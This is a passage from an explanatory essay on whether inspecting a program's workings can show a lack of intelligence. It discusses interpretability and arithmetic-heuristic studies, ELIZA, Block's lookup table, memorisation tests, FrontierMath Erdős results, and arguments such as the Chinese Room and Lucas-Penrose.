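Another experiment tested how widely the model can use a single concept. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the right one for China. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times (40 per cent), or 101 times (53 per cent) at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other form.

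The success rate is modest for a claim about general mechanisms, but chance can't explain it, because success required the right answer to rank above every other token in the vocabulary.

Many abilities don't depend on these components. After reading a Spanish passage, the model could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping the "Spanish" component for the "French" one changed the author from García Márquez to Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The researchers also deleted the ten most active components at each position across a range of layers. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgements barely fell. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues think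 this is because the model then doesn't have to hold the steps internally.

The researchers compare their findings to the "global workspace", a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic invited outside commentary, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. The two mention that the study was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions, so they were closer to collaborators than to referees. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings neither demonstrate subjective experience nor rule it out.

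The limitation that matters for problem-solving is that the lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the components it identifies account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Most of what happens inside the model is still unknown.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found something much less impressive inside language models. The researchers examined four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, as they answered problems such as "226 − 68 =" in a single token. To find which parts mattered, they ran the model on one problem, replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, and checked whether the answer changed. The parts they identified accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, and in the later layers about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

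Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those ending in 8. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They classified 91 per cent of the important neurons as following rules of this sort.

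They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent. It fell less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because other rules still supported the right answer. The model also made mistakes that a proper algorithm wouldn't. If anything, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but they supported the correct answer less strongly.

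Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise arithmetic nor learn a robust algorithm for it, and that improving their mathematics may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. This seriously weakens the idea that networks naturally discover general methods, as the small network did with its dials. That network was trained only on modular addition, for thousands of passes, and weight decay pushed it towards a compact solution. A language model is trained on sums scattered among other text, and a rough set of rules may work well enough.

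But the contrast with Claude 3.5 Haiku is smaller than it looks, because "near 92" and "ends in 5" are also narrow rules. They are reliable together because, if the estimate is off by less than 5 and the last digit is right, the nearest number with that digit is always the correct sum. People who add in columns also rely on a memorised table of one-digit sums. Whether a mechanism is general depends on how its parts work together over the whole range of problems, not just on what the parts are. Llama3-8B's errors are better evidence that its method is narrow than its use of rules is.

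The result itself also calls for caution. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rules by looking for patterns that humans recognise, and multiplication modulo a prime also looked messy until someone found the right description. The knockout tests show that these neurons matter, but they can't rule out a neater account of what the neurons do together. Llama3-8B encodes any number up to 1,000 as one token, so its input lacks the separate digits that column subtraction needs. The models also had to answer without writing down any steps, whereas people usually do long subtraction in steps.

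### Predicting orbits without gravity

A mechanism can also generalize within one task and be useless for the next. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted them very accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. They asked whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the pull between two bodies weakens with the square of the distance, or only how orbits tend to continue.

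Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned the law by studying how it extrapolated from a little new information, rather than by searching its weights. They reasoned that extrapolation shows what a system has learned, much as a physicist who knows Newton's laws needs only a few measurements to make good guesses about the rest. They trained the network a little further on a small set of examples giving the true force on a planet at each point. A network that already represented the forces should have learned to predict them well from these examples. This one predicted them poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions was nonsense. The formula also changed with the sample of solar systems.

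They also developed a more general test, which is easiest to see in the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers invent an arbitrary rule that labels each position 0 or 1, give the network a few examples, and see how it labels the rest. They repeat this with many invented rules and calculate two quantities:

respecting state = P(same label | same position)

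distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different positions)

A network that relies on board positions should score high on both measures. One that gave every game the same label would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. The Othello networks tended to group games by which moves were legal next, even when the positions differed. They needed only the legal moves to make their predictions, and those moves give less information than the full position.

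The test is demanding and arguably fair. Kepler used ellipses to predict the planets' paths without knowing about gravity, and he had clearly learned something. But Newton's laws also apply to problems that have nothing to do with extending an orbit. Accurate predictions had hidden that difference, which is the one to look for when judging intelligence.

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton*, tracing part of the network's failure to its tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token with random starting weights, so two neighbouring points started out as unrelated as two random words. Training only partly repaired this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained network's token weights, a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without a decent map, the network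 couldn't compute distances, so it could hardly have found a law that depends on them.

They made three changes. The network received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which keeps neighbouring points close together. It trained on slightly noisy inputs, so that small errors wouldn't snowball when it predicted many steps ahead. With these two changes it learned to fit ellipses to the planets' paths, as Kepler did. The third change was to let it see only the most recent positions. In Newtonian mechanics, these are all one needs, because over a short time step Δ*t*:

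next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. A network given only part of the orbit can't fit an ellipse to it, and Liu and colleagues found that such a network represented forces instead.

This shows that the original failure wasn't a limit of such networks in general. It is weaker evidence that they would discover an unknown law by themselves, because the researchers already knew that recent positions were enough and restricted the network to those. They reasonably describe their changes as simple assumptions that contain little information about any particular law, but a person still had to choose the right assumptions.

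The three changes are all visible in the code, so a reader who knew what to look for could have spotted the obstacle there.

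## Programs that inspection does expose

Some programs contain so little that reading them does show a lack of intelligence. ELIZA is the standard example. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, describe finding a printout in Joseph Weizenbaum's archives at MIT. It contained nearly all of the program's code and an early version of DOCTOR, the script that made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist. They ran the program on a restored copy of the 1960s operating system for which Weizenbaum wrote it, using software that imitates an IBM 7094 computer.

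The program finds words and rearranges them, while the script lists the words to look for and the replies to build. Someone who read only the program would learn nothing about psychotherapy, just as a reader of microgpt learns nothing about names. But the script consists of ordinary English words, so it too is easy to read, unlike a model's weights.

### How ELIZA answers

Suppose a user types "You don't agree with me", an example from Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. ELIZA's reply takes four steps:

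1. **Keyword.** ELIZA looks for words on its list and picks the one with the highest rank, which here is "you".
2. **Swapping.** It changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", which gives "I don't agree with you".
3. **Decomposition rule.** This is a pattern for cutting up the sentence. The one that fits here is: anything, then "I", then anything, then "you". The third part is "don't agree with".
4. **Reassembly rule.** This is a template with a gap in it: "Why do you think that I (third part) you?"

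The reply is "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" The script has several templates for the same pattern, and ELIZA uses them in turn, so a user doesn't see the same one twice in a row.

When a sentence contains several keywords, ELIZA responds to the highest-ranked one. In "My father is afraid of everybody", the word "father" outranks "everybody", so ELIZA asks what else comes to mind when the user thinks of their father. If there is no keyword, it may go back to an earlier sentence that contained "my". In one of Block's examples, the user has said that her boyfriend made her come to talk to ELIZA, and ELIZA answers a later remark by asking whether it is connected with that. ELIZA does this because the later remark contains no keyword, although it looks like a therapist making a connection. If there is no earlier sentence with "my" either, ELIZA uses a stock reply.

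None of these steps examines the third part of the sentence. If a user types "You purple me", the same rules produce "Why do you think that I purple you?", and anyone who has read the rules can predict this reply before trying it. All ELIZA does with the user's words is copy them into its reply, so it can't draw any conclusion from them or detect that they make no sense.

According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines and never intended to invent the chatbot. Users were still impressed, and Block mentions that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately. But Block adds that it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its abilities. A few well-chosen questions would have exposed ELIZA without anyone reading the code.

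### Block's lookup table

Block wanted a program that no question could expose. He started from a definition of intelligence in conversation as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be. He then described a machine that meets the definition:

1. Take every conversation that someone could type in an hour. There are a great many, but the number is finite.
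2. Have a large team of programmers pick out all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, and store them on tape.
3. When the judge types a sentence, find the stored conversations that begin with it, choose one at random, and print its second sentence.
4. When the judge types another sentence, find the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, choose one, and print its fourth. Continue like this until the hour is over.

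Imagining a specific person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, might help the programmers keep the replies consistent. The machine would then pass any one-hour conversation test, and with a longer table it would pass a longer test. According to Block, it still "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of and put in the table. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

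Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be intelligent in its own right, just as people are although their parents produced them. This is his reply to the objection that no machine could have any intelligence of its own because programmers are responsible for everything a computer does. He also doesn't require a machine to work as people do. If Martians turned out to be good company and wrote for our scientific journals, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology was different.

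His best example is a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. He will either draw both games or win one and lose one, which is an excellent result. A spectator who learned how he did it would rightly stop admiring his chess. Removing one of the grandmasters would also expose him immediately. No similar test would expose Block's machine, because it already has a reply to everything.

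*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows this. Legg and Hutter's definition, by contrast, counts the table as intelligent. The usual idea that intelligence includes solving *new* problems is hard to apply here, since a complete table already contains an answer to every question.

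### How big the table would be

Take texts of 1,000 characters, about half a page, written with 26 letters and a space. The number of possible texts is:

27¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³¹

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Leaving out the gibberish, which makes up most of these texts, doesn't help much. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ made sense, 10⁴³¹ would remain. Block considers a similar estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour's test. Even a short exchange in a tiny vocabulary requires too many entries. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries for twenty remarks of ten words each, using only the 850 words of Basic English.

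Block replied that his argument holds even if the machine would be bigger than the universe or would collapse into a black hole. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and such a definition fails if something could conceivably meet it without being intelligent.

Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), treats the size as the important part. Computational complexity is the study of how the resources a program needs grow with the size of its task. Each extra character multiplies the number of possible texts by 27, which is exponential growth. The attention step in microgpt grows much more slowly, because it compares each token with itself and all the earlier ones:

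| Length of text | Possible texts | Comparisons by one attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10¹⁴³¹ | 500,500 |
| 2,000 | 10²⁸⁶³ | 2,001,000 |

(The last column assumes microgpt has no 16-token limit.) Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons but squares the number of possible texts. In Aaronson's view, nobody can sensibly deny that *some* program could pass a conversation test of any fixed length, because a lookup table could. The remaining dispute is over whether an efficient program could pass, and any program that passes without an exponential amount of storage must be doing something other than looking up replies.

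Block anticipated this move too. Anyone who adds "and it must do this efficiently" to the definition is already judging the machine by its internal workings, as he argued we should. That seems right, but it concedes little, because the requirement concerns how much a program stores and computes and doesn't require any of its operations to look like thought.

Block also argues that efficiency isn't enough. A computer could in principle produce someone's replies by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body, with no exponential growth, and he thinks this computer wouldn't be intelligent either. This example is much less convincing than the table. The trouble with the table was that its replies only repeated what its programmers had already thought of, but nobody would have thought of the simulated person's replies before the computer calculated them.

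Yudkowsky asks where the table came from. A table of sensible replies is extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so something must have selected it from all the possible tables. If someone built it by simulating a human brain and recording the results, then it is like a mobile phone, which can produce philosophical talk without being a philosopher because a person is speaking at the other end. If someone happened to pull it out of a heap of random tables, Yudkowsky doesn't think it would be conscious, but in that case the inventor of the thought experiment has stipulated the luck.

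Yudkowsky's essay is about consciousness, but its question works just as well for intelligence, and the answer largely agrees with Block's. Finding a table inside a machine suggests that the intelligence behind its replies belonged to whoever filled in the table. In 2008, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to a chatbot that remixes what people have written about consciousness, whose remarks would trace back to conscious authors.

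### Language models and partial tables

Language models have learned from the writing of a vast number of people, so it is easy to compare them to a lookup table. In *I Had A Dream*, Aaronson describes a dream in which a fellow professor insisted that a language model is a giant lookup table, sliced up and recombined to disguise what is going on. He began to reply that the number of possible questions grows exponentially, but she interrupted him.

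The arithmetic supports Aaronson. The compressed version of Mistral Large 4 takes up about 4.9 trillion bits. If those bits were a complete table, and each answer took only one bit, enough for a yes or a no, the table could cover all 282 billion texts of eight characters. It could not cover the 7.6 trillion texts of nine characters, which are still shorter than "good morning".

The professor might say that the table is compressed, but the same could be said of how a child adds. A complete table of the sums of two twenty-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, while a child who knows the hundred sums of single digits and how to carry can work out any of them. If a method that gives correct answers nobody has ever stored counts as a compressed table, then calling something a compressed table is no longer a criticism.

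A model can still have memorised part of what people test it on. Block noted that a machine which only had to converse as well as most people do, with lapses of attention and rambling, might get by with a fairly small set of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. Similarly, a model trained on a published exam and its answers may get its score partly from memory and partly from a method that would also work on other questions, and the score alone doesn't show how much came from each.

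### Tests with altered problems

One way to separate the two is to change the questions. Take a school problem: Maria has 5 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7 pencils, so how many does she have left? The answer is 53. A tester could alter it in several ways:

| Alteration | Correct answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 6 boxes of 14 pencils, 9 given away | 75 | 53, from memory |
| Three of the pencils are shorter than the rest | 53 | 50, from subtracting every number mentioned |
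| Maria gives away 2 *boxes* | 36 | 58, from the familiar steps |

Changing the numbers in a problem exposes a program that has stored the answer. The other two changes expose a program that applies a stored procedure, such as "multiply, then subtract", regardless of the problem's content.

If the altered problems are as hard as the originals, the drop in the score gives a rough estimate of how much the program had memorised. Let *m* be the share of the original problems whose answers it has stored, and *s* its success rate on problems it has to work out:

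score on originals = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

score on altered problems = *s*

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent on the originals and 60 per cent on the altered versions. Then *m*, the share of the exam it had memorised, is (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 75 per cent. But the model can solve 60 per cent of problems it hasn't memorised, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole score.

The estimate depends on its assumptions. Bigger numbers and unusual conditions can make a problem harder for anyone, so testers should also give both versions to people. A small drop doesn't prove that the method is general. The narrow arithmetic rules inside Llama3-8B apply to whole ranges of numbers, so they would still work after many changes of number but fail in other cases.

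### Tests with unsolved problems

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but it is hard to know that nobody has solved it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed these problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website. GPT-5 had actually found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about, which was useful but closer to looking up an answer than to solving a problem.

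Bloom later helped to design a more careful test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose those that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 unsolved problems on his website. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. An AI model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so no human has to judge whether the argument is correct. The model gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to 300 dollars and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

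Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, ran five models. GPT-6 Astra, in a version from before its release, solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with more money, and these brought its total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
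| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The two that counted towards the official score were 74 and 126. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures produced nothing.

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. For example, the 16 selections from {1, 2, 4, 8}, counting the empty one, have the sums 0 to 15. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is 7 instead of 8. A set of *n* numbers has 2ⁿ selections, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The largest number is 0.5 of 2ⁿ in the first set and about 0.44 in the second, and mathematicians had got the fraction down to roughly 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved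 the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough.

Stored answers can't explain this, and the repeated successes are further evidence against them. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126. A program that replayed one stored proof would presumably have given the same argument each time.

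They caution that a solution to an open problem may combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small adjustment everyone had missed. This matters to a mathematician who wants new ideas, but it matters less to someone asking whether a program merely retrieves answers, because finding the right combination is part of solving the problem.

Later results have overtaken the September score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page of running results, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure any one model's performance. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 AI-generated papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company claims to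 have solved at least 372 of the 4,000 problems it tried, or about 9 per cent. Only 127 of those solutions come with code that guarantees their logic, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which problems its agents failed on. The release is strong evidence of ability if even the checked solutions hold up, but Epoch AI's test is more useful for working out how often a model succeeds and at what cost.

Failure on these problems is very weak evidence of anything, because nearly every human mathematician would also score zero. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page AI proof of another Erdős problem whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

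The First Proof project avoids part of this difficulty by using problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but never published, so the problems are new to the models but known to be solvable. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and expert referees passed at least one answer on seven of them.

### A criterion for reading the workings

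Evidence counts against a program's intelligence when it shows both that the program's successes are stored or scripted and that it fails on new cases. Stored answers alone aren't enough, because people memorize the multiplication table too, and that doesn't count against them if they can also multiply numbers that aren't in it. Failure alone isn't enough either, because a program may lack the information it needs, as a model can when it has to count the letters in a word but receives the word as tokens that don't show them.

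Exposing a program by inspection means using its workings to predict a failure and then checking the prediction. A reader of ELIZA's rules can predict that if you type the nonsensical "You purple me", it will ask why you think it purples you. Early in training, the modular-addition network's weights amounted to a table of sums, so a reader could predict that it would fail on sums outside the table, and it did.

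A complete table of answers can't exist, and every partial table has gaps that a tester can look for. Knowing only that a program multiplies and adds doesn't help a tester find where it fails. Someone persuaded by Block will still find the criterion too lenient, because his complete table, if it existed, could never fail on a new case, since no case would be new to it. They would have to condemn a program for storing its answers even if it never made a mistake.

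## Arguments that no algorithm could be intelligent

Anyone who accepts Block's verdict on the lookup table has to look inside a machine before judging whether it is intelligent. Other philosophers think this is unnecessary because no program could be intelligent, whatever its code. Some say a program must lack experience, others say understanding, and a few say the capacity to solve certain problems.

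### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Leibniz gave an early version in the *Monadology* of 1714, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. He imagines a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor can walk in as if into a mill. The visitor finds only parts pushing one another, and "never anything by which to explain a perception". Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to something without parts, and not to a machine.

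Leibniz was writing about perception, which here means roughly having experiences, so his argument differs from the similar-sounding claim that nothing in an AI system's operations looks like thought. His conclusion also covers brains, since a visitor to an enlarged brain would see cells squirting chemicals at one another. The comparison with brains doesn't count against his argument, because he didn't think matter of any kind could explain perception. He designed a calculating machine himself, so he didn't doubt that machines could do useful mental work.

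A clever visitor to an enlarged cash register would also see only gears, but could work out from them that the register adds. Leibniz's defenders think experience is different, because no amount of studying a machine's gears would reveal it. Philosophers still disagree about whether they are right, but the answer wouldn't help anyone predict which problems a machine can solve.

### The Chinese Room

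Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself inside the machine, doing its work. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. People infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's program could make similar inferences because it had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts claimed that the program literally understood the stories.

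Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a lot of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. The rules identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes and specify which ones to pass out in response to the ones people pass in. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols include a story and questions about it, and the symbols he passes out are the answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what any of the symbols mean.

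The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the argument like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

"Strong AI" is Searle's name for the view that the right program is enough to make a computer a mind. In 1984 he gave a more general argument, which relies on the difference between syntax (the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them) and semantics (what the symbols mean):

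1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore programs alone are not enough for minds.

Searle uses the room to support premise 3. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards the brain as a machine, and he allows that Martians with a different chemistry might think too. But he claims that running a program is never enough by itself to make something think.

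Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the notes and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle infers that nothing in the system understands it either.

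That last inference is doubtful. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve equations that help us catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole, another philosopher, suggests asking the room, in Chinese, where it lives and what it had for breakfast. The answers won't be Searle's, because his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. Cole argues that if anyone understands the questions, it is a distinct person created by the running program, so what Searle understands is irrelevant. He compares this to one games console running several characters who know different things.

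Searle thinks this begs the question. He says the only reason to believe in a second person is that the room gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He adds that, by the same reasoning, his stomach might understand something, since it too can be described as processing information. The stomach is a weak example, because it can't answer questions as the room does. Critics also accuse Searle of begging the question. Tim Crane, who agrees with him that symbol manipulation isn't enough, still thinks Searle in effect just denies the central thesis of AI. Both complaints seem fair. The thought experiment shows that someone can carry out a program's steps without understanding what they achieve, but neither side has an independent test for whether anything else in the room understands.

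The case is also very hard to imagine properly. Mistral Large 4 uses about 50 billion weights for each token, so a man doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need about 1,600 years per token. Memorising all trillion weights, at one a second, would take him about 32,000 years. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Light does consist of them, but a hand moves the magnet far too slowly to produce visible ones. The comparison is a good reason to distrust an intuition about a slow computer, though it doesn't show that a fast one understands anything.

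Some critics agree with Searle about the room but propose putting the computer in a robot, where it could connect "hamburger" with hamburgers by seeing and handling them. Searle replies that the camera would only send the man more symbols. He wouldn't know that they came from a camera, or that the symbols he sent out moved the robot's arm. Searle adds that these critics concede his main point, because they require something more than a program. Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world. Fodor thought other links might work but admitted that nobody knew which ones.

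Some critics also dispute Premise 1, because a running program is a physical process and not just a text. David Chalmers parodies the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle would presumably answer that the crumbliness comes from the flour and the heat. He thinks understanding similarly depends on the brain's chemistry, or on something with the same powers, because the same program could run on water pipes, which he thinks would understand nothing.

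Searle's argument doesn't limit what a program can do, since he assumes from the start that the room answers perfectly. He agrees that we should attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we learned that it was running a program. Weizenbaum's observer stopped considering ELIZA intelligent after reading a few simple procedures, but Searle would change his mind about the robot after finding any program, however complex.

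Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, attributes AI's mistakes, such as crashes by self-driving cars, to a lack of understanding, on the grounds that computation "cannot understand anything at all". The Chinese Room can't support this explanation, because the man in the room makes no mistakes. If a program can answer perfectly without understanding, then lack of understanding doesn't explain why another program answers badly. Bishop also wrote that seven decades of work had brought almost no progress in getting machines to apply knowledge from one domain to another. This claim about ability has become much harder to defend since 2021.

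### Learning meaning from form

Emily Bender's argument that nothing can learn meaning from form alone does predict failures. She and Alexander Koller presented it in 2020 in *Climbing towards NLU*. By form they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between an expression and what someone uses it to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. Their argument is roughly this:

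1. A language model learns only from form.
2. Meaning connects form with something outside it.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information for a learner to discover that connection.
4. Therefore a language model can't learn meaning.

Their main illustration is an octopus. Two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, without ever having seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It manages small talk well, and when A describes a new coconut catapult, it can get away with a vague compliment. But when a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

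The octopus is a poor analogy for a modern model. It has seen only the messages between two islanders and would certainly struggle to answer A, whereas a model's training text includes a great many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. Chatbots now give sensible answers to questions like A's, so if the argument implies that they can't, it is wrong.

It is harder to say whether language models understand their answers. Suppose someone knows the distances between a hundred cities and nothing else about them. She can draw an accurate map, though she won't know which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. Similarly, text may contain enough information for a learner to work out how things in the world relate to one another. But the map-maker has never connected any of her dots with an actual city, so Bender and Koller could say that she still lacks what they call meaning.

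In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a word doesn't always need a direct connection to things to have meaning, because a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Most people have never seen an electron, for instance, and know the word mainly through other words. A critic can answer that people connect at least some words directly with things, and that the rest depend on those.

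Premise 1 is also out of date for many systems. Developers now train models on images as well as text, and reward them when the code they write works. Bender and Koller allowed that a system given additional data of this kind might learn meaning, to the extent that the data represents it. Unlike Searle's, their argument therefore applies to a particular way of training and doesn't rule out intelligent algorithms in general.

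### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can solve some problems that no algorithm can.

Their argument is about formal systems. A formal system consists of some axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, so a program can print out its theorems one after another. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and that statement's negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any system F that can handle basic arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to this:

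G: "F does not prove G."

Suppose F proved G. Checking a proof is mechanical, so F could also prove that it had proved G. But that contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true.

Lucas and Penrose turn this into an argument about minds:

1. Suppose an algorithm, F, produces exactly the mathematical statements that a human mathematician could establish.
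2. F is consistent, because the mathematician's reasoning is.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F doesn't prove G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. She can therefore establish a statement that F doesn't produce, which contradicts step 1.

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that step 4 is too strong. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician also has to establish that F is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if F produces everything she can establish, she can't establish that F is consistent.

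A mathematician may feel sure that her reasoning is consistent, but so did Gottlob Frege. He had spent years on a system of axioms for arithmetic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that it led to a contradiction. Penrose later revised his argument to deal with such objections. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem is the assumption that we know our own reasoning to be sound, which leads to a contradiction even if we aren't machines.

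Being unable to prove a sentence like G is also weak evidence against a program's intelligence, because people have similar limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradicting themselves, but that doesn't make Lucas less intelligent. Similarly, F can't prove its own G, but a different program can.

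Step 2 is also a problem, because people make mistakes. Language models also make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent an inconsistent system from producing G. In a 1947 lecture, Turing took the relevant theorems to mean that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent, and pointed out that they don't limit a machine that is allowed to make mistakes.

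If the argument were sound, no program could establish everything that human mathematicians can. Even then, it wouldn't identify any problem mathematicians care about that a program couldn't solve, because G is an enormous and artificial statement about whole numbers. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős problems don't refute Lucas and Penrose, whose argument is about what is possible in principle. But nobody could have used that argument to predict which of those problems a machine would solve.

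### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a much bolder prediction in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that no machine will ever equal human intelligence. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the book, lays out their reasoning, which in short is:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Mathematics can't provide a model that predicts how a complex system will behave.
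3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. Therefore human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

A complex system, in their sense, depends on much more of its past than the last step or two, and describing it by averages loses information. Turbulent water is one of their simplest examples. They argue that even an approximate model of such a system fails because its errors grow exponentially. An error of one millionth that doubles at every step will exceed 1 after 20 steps.

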